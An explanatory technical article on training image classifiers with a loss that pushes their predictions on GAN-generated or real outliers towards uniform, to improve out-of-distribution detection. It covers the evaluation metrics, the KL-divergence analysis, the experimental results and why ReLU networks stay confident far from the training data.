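# Training classifiers on GAN-generated outliers with uniform predictions

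## What outlier detection and generative adversarial networks are

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort photographs of house numbers into the ten digits. In use, it will also receive inputs that belong to none of those classes, such as images of a letter, a dog or static. It can only output a digit for these, often with high confidence. Outlier detection, which most papers call out-of-distribution detection, is the task of identifying such inputs so that a system can withhold its output or pass the case to a person.

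In-distribution data are inputs from the distribution that supplied the training data. An outlier is an input from a different distribution that belongs to none of the known classes. One way to prepare a classifier for outliers is to train it on artificial ones. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learn by competing, generates these outliers during training, and the classifier learns to assign equal probability to every class when it receives one. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee et al., 2017) describes how to train the classifier and the GAN together in this way.

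### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier with K classes outputs K numbers, one per class, which go by the name of logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(y=i\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ for the input $x$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence, in this case 0.67.

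Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one for every input, even static, because the denominator has no term for "none of these". *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes this assumption explicit by writing the softmax output as a probability conditional on the input belonging to a known class. So a probability of 0.95 for "7" doesn't measure whether the image shows a digit, only that if it does, the digit is very probably a 7.

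Static could produce equal logits, and hence a confidence of only 1/K, but it rarely does. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Doubling the logits above to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. High confidence also isn't limited to inputs near the training data. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) points out that any increase in the top score raises that class's probability and lowers the others, wherever the input lies. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

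They found that confidence still tends to be lower on outliers than on in-distribution inputs, even when it is far too high on both. The simplest detector therefore accepts an input if $\max_y P(y\mid x)\ge\delta$, where $\delta$ is a chosen threshold, and rejects it as an outlier otherwise. This method requires no extra training and became the baseline for later methods.

### Measuring a detector

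Papers mostly report two numbers, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the confidence threshold changes. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher confidence than a random outlier, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

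In a small example, twenty in-distribution inputs have confidences of 0.99 (ten inputs), 0.80 (nine) and 0.45 (one), and five outliers have confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. There are 100 ways to pair an in-distribution input with an outlier. The in-distribution input has the higher confidence in all 50 pairs that include an input at 0.99, in 27 of the pairs that include an input at 0.80, and in one that includes the input at 0.45. That is 78 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. For FPR95, a threshold of 0.80 accepts nineteen of the twenty in-distribution inputs, exactly 95%. It also accepts two of the five outliers, so the FPR95 is 40%.

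Lee and colleagues instead report the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, which is the share of outliers rejected at the same threshold. It equals 100% minus FPR95, or 60% in the example.

FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in which class they treat as positive. The definition above treats in-distribution inputs as the positive class, as do *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the example, catching at least 95% of five outliers means catching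 all five. The threshold must then be above 0.95, which rejects ten of the twenty in-distribution inputs and gives an FPR95 of 50% for the same detector. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found both conventions in use and warned that the two figures are different metrics under one name. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the classes leaves the ranking of each pair intact.

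In the first tests of the thresholding detector, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured respectable AUROCs of 90% for handwritten digits against noise, 85% for digits against typeface letters, and 95% for small photographs of animals and vehicles against photographs of scenes. Lee and colleagues got much worse results when they used the same detector with a different network, ordinarily trained on those animal and vehicle photographs. It scored 40.7% against indoor and outdoor scenes, which is below chance because the outliers tended to get higher confidence. Against noise it scored 10.2%, where Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured 97%. The networks differed considerably (about 80% classification accuracy in one case and 95% in the other), and the noise may have differed too. Still, the detector's performance varies so much with the classifier that there is good reason to work on how the classifier learns,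 as Lee and colleagues concluded.

### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

To train a classifier towards even predictions, one needs a measure of unevenness. Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution $p$ is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 has an entropy of 0.83, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10.

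Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence $KL(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average, under $p$, of the log of the ratio of each outcome's probability under $p$ to its probability under $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions generally changes the value. If $U$ is the uniform distribution and $P$ is the three-class prediction, $KL(U\,\|\,P)$ is 0.31 and $KL(P\,\|\,U)$ is 0.27. For the sharper prediction, from logits of 4, 2 and 0, the values are 1.04 and 0.66. The gap widens because $KL(U\,\|\,P)$ grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, whereas $KL(P\,\|\,U)$ is $\log K$ minus the entropy of $P$ and so cannot exceed $\log K$. Lee and colleagues use $KL(U\,\|\,P)$ in their uniform-target loss, the training term that penalises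 uneven predictions on outliers.

A detector can also score an input by how far the classifier's prediction diverges from uniform, instead of by its maximum probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this and got very similar AUROCs.

### The generator and the discriminator

Ian Goodfellow, who introduced GANs with colleagues in 2014, compares them to a contest between a counterfeiter and the police. The counterfeiter is the generator $G$, a network that takes a vector $z$ of random numbers and outputs a sample $G(z)$, such as an image. The police are the discriminator $D$, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Both train on one objective, which $D$ pushes up and $G$ pushes down:

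$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term averages over real images and is highest when $D$ gives them probabilities near 1. The second averages over generated images and is highest when $D$ gives them probabilities near 0. The generator affects only the second term, which it learns to lower by producing images that $D$ classifies as real.

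Each training step draws a batch of real images and a batch of random vectors, then adjusts both networks slightly. The generator never receives the real images. It learns about them only through the discriminator's gradients, which indicate how a generated image would have to change to look more real. Goodfellow (2017) explains in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the discriminator in effect estimates the ratio of two densities. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_G$ are the densities of real and generated samples. When the two densities match everywhere, this output is 1/2 everywhere and neither network can improve. This is the equilibrium in theory, but Goodfellow notes that gradient descent on two competing networks is not guaranteed to reach it and that GANs often oscillate in practice.

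A GAN whose generator perfectly matched the training distribution would be useless as a source of outliers, because its samples would be indistinguishable from in-distribution data. A classifier trained to make uniform predictions on those samples would also become less confident about its own classes. Lee and colleagues therefore change the generator's objective so that it is trained to produce samples in the low-density region around the in-distribution data.

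GANs can also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different random vectors to the same few outputs. Goodfellow calls complete collapse rare but partial collapse common; for example, a batch of images may all show the same dog from different angles. On a toy dataset of several separate clusters, the generator can produce one cluster at a time, switching to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one. Goodfellow doubts the popular explanation that mode collapse comes from the divergence the standard objective minimises, because GANs trained to minimise $KL(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_G)$, which heavily penalises missing any part of the data, also produce only a few kinds of sample.

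*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse to judging real and generated images separately, which lets a generator satisfy the objective by moving all its samples barely past a single boundary. The paper's loss scores each generated image relative to a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real image. On a test set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, a generator trained with the classic loss produced 693 kinds and one trained with the new loss produced all 1,000. Both runs used the same two stabilising penalties. So mode collapse is no longer the routine problem it was in 2017, at least for generators that aim to reproduce the data. If a generator of outliers collapses, the classifier trains on only one narrow sort of outlier and sees none from the rest of the data's edge.

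### The image datasets and open-set recognition

The same few collections of small images recur in nearly all the experiments:

- MNIST: handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN: colour photographs of house numbers, also with ten digit classes, with 73,257 training images in the standard set.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, mainly animals and vehicles.
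- CIFAR-100: the same number of photographs in 100 classes that do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10, though some come close ("pickup truck" against "truck").
- LSUN: photographs of scenes, of which Lee and colleagues use 10,000 in ten categories.
- TinyImageNet: a 200-class subset of the large ImageNet collection, cut down to 64 by 64 pixels or smaller.

A typical experiment trains a classifier on one dataset and uses other datasets as the outliers. The difficulty of detecting them depends on which datasets are paired. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) counts CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near outliers, which are similar in content to the usual training sets but come from unseen classes, and MNIST and SVHN as far outliers.

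Open-set recognition is closely related to outlier detection, and much of the work on generated outliers comes from it. The model must label inputs from the known classes correctly and mark everything else "unknown", as a classifier with an outlier detector would. The two fields use different benchmarks. In the open-set benchmarks described by Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a model trains on K of a dataset's N classes and is tested on all N. *Open Horizons* (2025), for example, trains on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The unknowns then have the same camera style and resolution as the training images and differ only in what they show, whereas an outlier from another dataset may be detectable from its style or resolution alone.

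Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran the same methods on outlier detection and open-set recognition benchmarks in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. Plain confidence thresholding averaged an AUROC of 93.4% over six outside datasets and 88.9% over four tests with held-out classes, falling to 79.8% on TinyImageNet. Methods that did well on one type of benchmark generally did well on the other, so open-set recognition results are relevant to outlier detection, with some allowance for the open-set tests being harder.

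### The shortage of real outliers

One way to teach a classifier about outliers is to train it on real ones, as outlier exposure does with a large, varied dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced the method, acknowledge that it may be difficult to know in advance which outliers a system will meet. Unlike in-distribution data, outliers have no definition one can sample from. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kangaroo, which a car may meet even though it is missing from driving datasets made up of common urban objects.

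Sometimes the kind of outlier is known, but examples are scarce. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detecting faults in factory machines from their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are easy to gather, but machines seldom break, so varied recordings of broken ones are hard to collect. It is also hard to assemble a large, varied set of outlier text for translation from a less widely spoken language.

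Detectors trained on outliers do worse when those outliers do not resemble the ones met in use. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) still treats this as an open problem. Wang and colleagues add that, for large image collections, outside data that reflects the range of possible shifts is not straightforward to find. Because nobody can sample every type of outlier, Lee and colleagues proposed in 2017 to train a generator to supply the ones closest to the data.

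## The loss that pushes predictions on outliers towards uniform

Lee and colleagues add one term to the usual classification loss and call the sum the confidence loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\left[KL\left(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. The first term is the cross-entropy on labelled data, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The second is the uniform-target loss, which reaches zero only when every class gets probability $1/K$ on every outlier. Beta sets how much the second term counts. $P_{\text{out}}$ can be any source of outliers, such as a real dataset, random noise or a generator, so one can study the loss with real outliers first.

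Hendrycks and colleagues write the same term as the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_i\log p_i$, which exceeds $KL(U\,\|\,P)$ by the constant $\log K$ and so trains the network identically. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed it for open-set recognition as the "Entropic Open-Set loss". They reasoned that we don't know which classes an unknown input relates to, and that the uniform distribution expresses this. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) uses the loss to fine-tune a plant disease classifier.

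### The gradient on the logits

The softmax gives $\log p_i=z_i-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Substituting this into the divergence leaves

$$KL(U\,\|\,P)=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_i z_i-\log K$$

and the derivative with respect to logit $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,KL(U\,\|\,P)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\frac{1}{K}$$

Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit of every class whose probability is above $1/K$ and raises the others, each in proportion to the difference between its probability and $1/K$. On a labelled image, the cross-entropy gradient is $p_k-1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for the rest. An outlier thus acts like a training image that carries all $K$ labels, each with weight $1/K$.

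If a ten-class classifier assigns an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine, the gradient is 0.81 on the top logit and −0.09 on each of the others. These always sum to zero because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Dhamija and colleagues studied how a network produces equal logits. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, which are the outputs of the previous layer. If the last layer has no constant (bias) terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and minimises the loss. A long feature vector can also minimise the loss if it is orthogonal to all the weight vectors, but in their experiments on handwritten digits, the features of unknown characters did shrink. These features still overlapped somewhat with those of the digits, so they extended the loss to drive the features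 of outliers towards zero length and keep those of known classes above a minimum length.

### The two directions of the divergence

One could also penalise the reverse divergence, $KL(P\,\|\,U)$, which equals $\log K$ minus the entropy of the prediction. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) gives the gradient of the entropy, and changing its sign gives the gradient of the reverse divergence, $p_k\left(\log p_k+H(P)\right)$. The table compares the two directions for ten classes, where the probability left over from one class is spread evenly over the other nine.

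| Confidence | $KL(U\,\|\,P)$ | $KL(P\,\|\,U)$ | Top-logit gradient of $KL(U\,\|\,P)$ | Top-logit gradient of $KL(P\,\|\,U)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.91 | 1.85 | 1.80 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 0.9991 | 5.99 | 2.29 | 0.90 | 0.008 |

At a confidence of 0.91, the two losses are almost equal, but the forward direction pushes the top logit down more than twice as hard. At 0.9991, it pushes about a hundred times as hard.

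The two directions weight the log-probabilities differently. The forward direction gives every class's log-probability a fixed weight of $1/K$, even when the probability is tiny, so the loss has no upper limit. With ten classes, the loss grows by about 0.9 for each unit the top logit gains over the others. The gradient is still bounded, since $p_k-1/K$ can never exceed $1-1/K$, so a very confident outlier does not destabilise training. The reverse direction weights each class's log-probability by the class's own probability. A class that is nearly ruled out contributes almost nothing, because $p\log p$ goes to zero with $p$. The loss is almost flat near its maximum of $\log K$ (2.30 for ten classes), so the reverse direction provides very little correction when the classifier is most overconfident.

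Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, train their classifier with the forward direction because they say it gives stronger gradients towards uniform. This is true only for confident predictions; in the table's ten-class setting, the reverse direction has the larger gradient up to a confidence of about 0.73. But ordinary classifiers often give outliers much higher confidence than that, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found with random noise, so the forward direction is the sensible choice.

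There is little experimental evidence for choosing between the two directions. Pereyra and colleagues compared them, but on labelled training data, to improve accuracy. The reverse direction did better in language modelling and the forward direction slightly better in translation. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 6.77% with the reverse direction and 6.89% with the forward one. These results don't show which direction is better on outliers, where the classifier starts out confident and wrong.

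### What an ideal classifier would learn

Suppose the classifier is flexible enough to output any probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_K$ at each point $x$. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of the data and of the training outliers there, and $P(k\mid x)$ the true probability of class $k$ for an in-distribution input at $x$. Leaving out constants, the point contributes to the confidence loss

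$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[p_{\text{in}}(x)P(k\mid x)+\frac{\beta\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\right]\log q_k$$

Call the bracket $a_k$. Minimising $-\sum_k a_k\log q_k$ subject to the $q_k$ summing to one, with a Lagrange multiplier, makes $q_k$ proportional to $a_k$. The brackets add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x)+\beta p_{\text{out}}(x)$, so

$$q_k=w(x)\,P(k\mid x)+\frac{1-w(x)}{K},\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\beta\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

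The ideal prediction at a point blends the true class probabilities with the uniform distribution, in proportions that depend on the ratio of data to training outliers there. With ten classes, beta set to 1 and an unambiguous label, confidence is 0.91 where data are nine times as dense as outliers, 0.55 where the two are equally dense, and 0.19 where outliers are nine times as dense as data.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove the same formula in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They interpret $w(x)$ as the probability that an input at $x$ is in-distribution when data and outliers are mixed in the ratio of 1 to beta. A network trained only to tell data from outliers would estimate this probability directly. So they also trained a network with two separate outputs, one to classify the data and one to tell data from outliers, and combined the two using the formula.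 With CIFAR-10 as data and varied photographs as outliers, the combination had a mean FPR95 of 16.1% over seven out-of-distribution test sets, compared with 15.2% for the confidence loss and 53.0% for ordinary training. The close agreement between the first two results, from quite different training methods, is good evidence that the formula approximately describes what real networks learn.

The blend adds the same amount to each class's probability, so it never changes which class is most probable, and the uniform-target loss shouldn't reduce an ideal classifier's accuracy. Lee and colleagues had worried that it might, but found that it didn't, and they attributed this to the expressive power of deep networks.

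Beta scales the outlier density. Where labels are unambiguous, changing beta shifts every confidence but not their order, so the AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. This held in practice for CIFAR-10, where Bitterwolf and colleagues measured mean FPR95s between 14.3% and 16.2% for betas from 0.1 to 2. It did not hold for CIFAR-100, where the mean FPR95 was 52.4% with a beta of 0.1 and 33.3% with a beta of 2, and the small beta hurt detection of noise images and house numbers the most. One possible reason for the difference between the datasets is that labels are less certain with 100 classes, so changing beta can alter the order of the confidences. Another is that the formula describes a limit that a real network may approach very slowly. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a beta of 1 as the default.

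Besides the density ratio, confidence depends on how ambiguous the input is. If an in-distribution input is ambiguous, $P(k\mid x)$ is close to uniform, so confidence is low no matter how common such inputs are. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the ideal prediction for a photograph of that side is $1/K$ for each country. If the training outliers are photographs of poker chips, the ideal prediction for them is also $1/K$ for each country. No threshold on confidence can then separate these photographs from photographs of chips, although a network trained to tell them apart would do so easily.

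*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that doubt about which known class an input belongs to differs from doubt about whether it belongs to any, and argues that training on outliers does not remove the mismatch. The formula is a partial answer to this objection, because after such training confidence does carry information about where an input came from. But $w(x)$ compares the data with the training outliers, which may be nothing like the outliers the classifier meets in use. Where neither the data nor the training outliers have any density, $w(x)$ is zero divided by zero, and the classifier's output depends entirely on how the network extrapolates.

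### Unbalanced classes

In many real datasets, some classes are far more common than others. For such datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the target for outliers could be the class frequencies instead of the uniform distribution, although the uniform target worked well enough on the datasets they used. If $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$, the gradient on an outlier becomes $p_k-\pi_k$ and the ideal prediction becomes $w(x)P(k\mid x)+(1-w(x))\pi_k$.

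With either target, the density ratio causes problems when some classes are much rarer than others. Suppose one class has a hundred times as many training images as another, and data are nine times as dense as outliers around a typical image of the common class. Around an equally typical image of the rare class, with the same outlier density, data are only 0.09 times as dense as outliers. With ten classes, a beta of 1 and the uniform target, the ideal classifier's confidence is 0.91 on the common class's image and 0.17 on the rare class's image. It still labels the second image correctly, but a detector would very likely reject that image. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that several kinds of detector mistook inputs from rare classes for outliers.

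Switching to class frequencies can make results worse if nothing else changes. Suppose the common class makes up 50% of the data and the rare class 0.5%. The ideal classifier gives the rare image a probability of 0.46 for the common class and 0.09 for its own, so it mislabels the image. A clear outlier gets a confidence of 0.50, higher than the rare image's 0.46. Maximum probability no longer works as a score, so the detector has to measure how far a prediction lies from the class frequencies.

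In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) take this route for classifiers that are already trained. They show that detectors that assume outliers are spread evenly over the classes fail when the classifier learned from unbalanced data. One of their remedies reweights a detector's scores by how similar the classifier's output is to the class frequencies, and they report that this improves detection.

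*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) calls the uniform target "an ineffective prior" for long-tailed data. It trains an extra class for outliers instead, as did *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (2023). *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), however, keeps the divergence from uniform as its outlier loss.

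### Training on real outliers

Before adding a generator, Lee and colleagues tested the confidence loss with real images as the training outliers. They first used SVHN (house numbers) as the data and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) as the outliers, then swapped the two. The classifier was a 13-layer VGG-style network, and the detector rejected images when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. The table gives the share of outliers rejected at the threshold that accepts 95% of the data.

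| Data | Test outliers | Usual loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (also the training outliers) | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (also the training outliers) | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% |
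| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

With SVHN as the in-distribution data, detection became nearly perfect on every outlier set, including the three that supplied no training outliers. With CIFAR-10, the classifier learned to reject SVHN images and almost nothing else. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet fell from 39.6% to 31.8%, further below chance. Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.2% on SVHN and from 80.1% to 80.6% on CIFAR-10. A second network, AlexNet, showed the same pattern. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, its detection of SVHN rose from 12.8% to 99.6%, while its detection of LSUN fell from 10.7% to 8.1%.

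The near-perfect figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Lee and colleagues tuned beta, the batch size and the learning rate on 1,000 images from each outlier set and reported the best test result. The failures on CIFAR-10 are more convincing because they occurred despite this tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided such tuning and fixed beta at 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

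Lee and colleagues explain this by saying that SVHN does not cover the other outliers. TinyImageNet and LSUN contain photographs of objects and scenes, as CIFAR-10 does. When CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, these photographs fall where the outlier density in the formula is high compared with that of house numbers. When SVHN supplies them, there are hardly any training outliers near these photographs, so the loss does not push the classifier towards uniform predictions on them. A classifier can satisfy the loss on outliers by learning to recognise house numbers. The formula does not account for the results on noise images, which resemble neither dataset. The classifier detected them perfectly in one direction and still failed badly in the other, so the network's extrapolation must have made the difference.

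Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 case with a network that was about 95% accurate instead of 80%. Training on SVHN cut the share of house numbers accepted from 60.5% to 0.03%. The mean FPR95 over seven other test sets barely changed, from 64.6% to 63.7%, but results on individual sets changed a lot. FPR95 fell from 75.7% to 41.3% on smoothed noise and rose from 52.7% to 92.0% on uniform noise. Mean AUROC rose a little, from 85.8% to 88.4%. The drop in detection that Lee and colleagues saw is therefore not inevitable, but neither experiment showed a dependable gain beyond house numbers.

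The same loss achieved 15.2% with varied photographs from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million. The test sets differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between 63.7% and 15.2%. Even training on these photographs helped little against near outliers, as the classifier still accepted 54.1% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 60.4% after ordinary training.

Variety appears to matter more than the number of images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for how rare outliers are. Ten classes gave 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%, and adding more barely helped. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers hardly improved on ordinary training. Cutting their large web collection to 50,000 images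 made a negligible difference. Outliers made by adding noise to images failed because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern.

Lee and colleagues concluded instead that training outliers should lie close to the data. They cite a test with SVHN as data in which TinyImageNet and LSUN were more useful training outliers than synthetic noise. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also favours near outliers, after training CIFAR-100 classifiers with SVHN, CIFAR-10 or specially generated near outliers and testing them on TinyImageNet. But real photographs differ from noise in variety as well as in closeness to the data. Closeness alone also cannot explain why results differed so much when SVHN and CIFAR-10 swapped roles as data and training outliers, since the distance between them stayed the same.

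## Whether training on nearby outliers lowers confidence far from the data

The confidence loss acts only where there are training outliers. A generator that samples the edge of the data supplies none farther out, so the method works only if the low confidence learned at the edge extends outward. Lee and colleagues' intuition was that the effect at the edge "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space", and they supported it with an experiment on points in a plane. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) ran a very similar experiment in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and got the opposite result.

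### The two experiments

Lee and colleagues drew two classes of points from two Gaussian distributions and limited the space to a square from −50 to 50 on each axis. Their network had two hidden layers of 500 units. They first trained it with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, and it remained overconfident in areas near the data. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the data and gave uniform predictions in the rest of the large square, including the area outside the smaller square, where it had no training outliers.

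This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closeness, because the outliers in the smaller square were also about six times as dense, with one per 16 square units instead of one per 100. Lee and colleagues expected that more outliers from the whole square would also have worked, but argued that nearby outliers achieve the effect with fewer samples.

Vernekar and colleagues centred their two classes at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They counted any point more than three standard deviations from both centres as an outlier. They trained a network like that of Lee and colleagues on outliers close to the two clusters, then tested it on outliers from the whole square from −50 to 50. The network made highly confident predictions for many points far from the data, so a confidence threshold could not separate data from outliers. The results were similar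 when they changed the number of hidden units or input dimensions.

The same loss worked well with training outliers drawn from the whole square instead. The network can therefore represent a good solution, but training on nearby outliers did not produce one.

### Why ReLU networks become confident far away

Both experiments used networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a network's confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled up.

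The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). If we fix which units are on, every layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so the logits are $f(x)=Vx+a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. There are finitely many on/off patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Each region is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

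As $\alpha$ grows, the points $\alpha x$ move outwards from an input $x$ along a straight line, so once this path leaves a convex region it can never return. There are finitely many regions, so the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves, and that region stretches to infinity.

Inside this last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$th row of $V$. Every logit is now a straight-line function of $\alpha$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the steepest slope $\langle v_k,x\rangle$. Its probability is

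$$P(k^*\mid\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{-\alpha\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle+a_l-a_{k^*}}}$$

Each exponent falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the sum goes to zero and the probability goes to 1.

Confidence can rise quickly. If a network with one input and two classes has logits of $2x$ and $x$ in its last region, its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises from 0.73 at $x=1$ to 0.99995 at $x=10$. Adding constants to the logits can delay this rise but not prevent it. With logits of $2x-20$ and $x$, the confidence is 0.5 at $x=20$ and 0.99995 at $x=30$.

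The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical in any region, which Hein and colleagues call a very weak condition. It applies to "almost any" input because two classes can tie for the steepest slope in exceptional directions. In those directions, the gap between the tied logits stays constant, so confidence doesn't approach 1. For a network's predictions to stay uniform at any distance from the data, all its classes would have to tie in every direction. Vernekar and colleagues consider this highly unlikely because nothing in the training enforces it.

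The confidence loss changes the weights but not the type of network, so the theorem still applies. Suppose a training outlier lies at $x=3$, and the network learns logits of $2x-3$ and $x$ for $x \ge 3$. The logits are equal at the outlier, so the uniform-target loss there is zero. At $x=13$, however, the confidence is 0.99995, because the loss constrains the logits at the outlier but not their slopes beyond it.

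A second outlier at $x=6$ would change this, because the same logits would give it a confidence of 0.95 and a large loss, so training would push the two slopes together. This may explain why the two experiments in the plane disagree. Lee and colleagues' smaller square contained outliers at many distances from the data, which penalises any difference in slope across that range. Outliers only near the clusters constrain the slopes much less. Even in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the theorem implies that high confidence almost certainly returns somewhere, evidently outside the square they plotted.

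The theorem doesn't cover sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. Vernekar and colleagues also tested these and again found confident predictions far from the data, though at fewer points. So replacing the ReLU would not by itself extend the low confidence on nearby outliers to points farther away.

Adjusting the softmax after training doesn't solve the problem either. Some detectors lower confidence overall by dividing every logit by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 1,000, the logits $2x$ and $x$ become $0.002x$ and $0.001x$, but confidence still reaches 0.99995, at $x=10{,}000$ instead of $x=10$. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem. They prove that in one older type, the radial basis function network, each class's probability approaches $1/K$ far from the data, because the logits are sums of bumps centred on the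 training points and all fade to zero.

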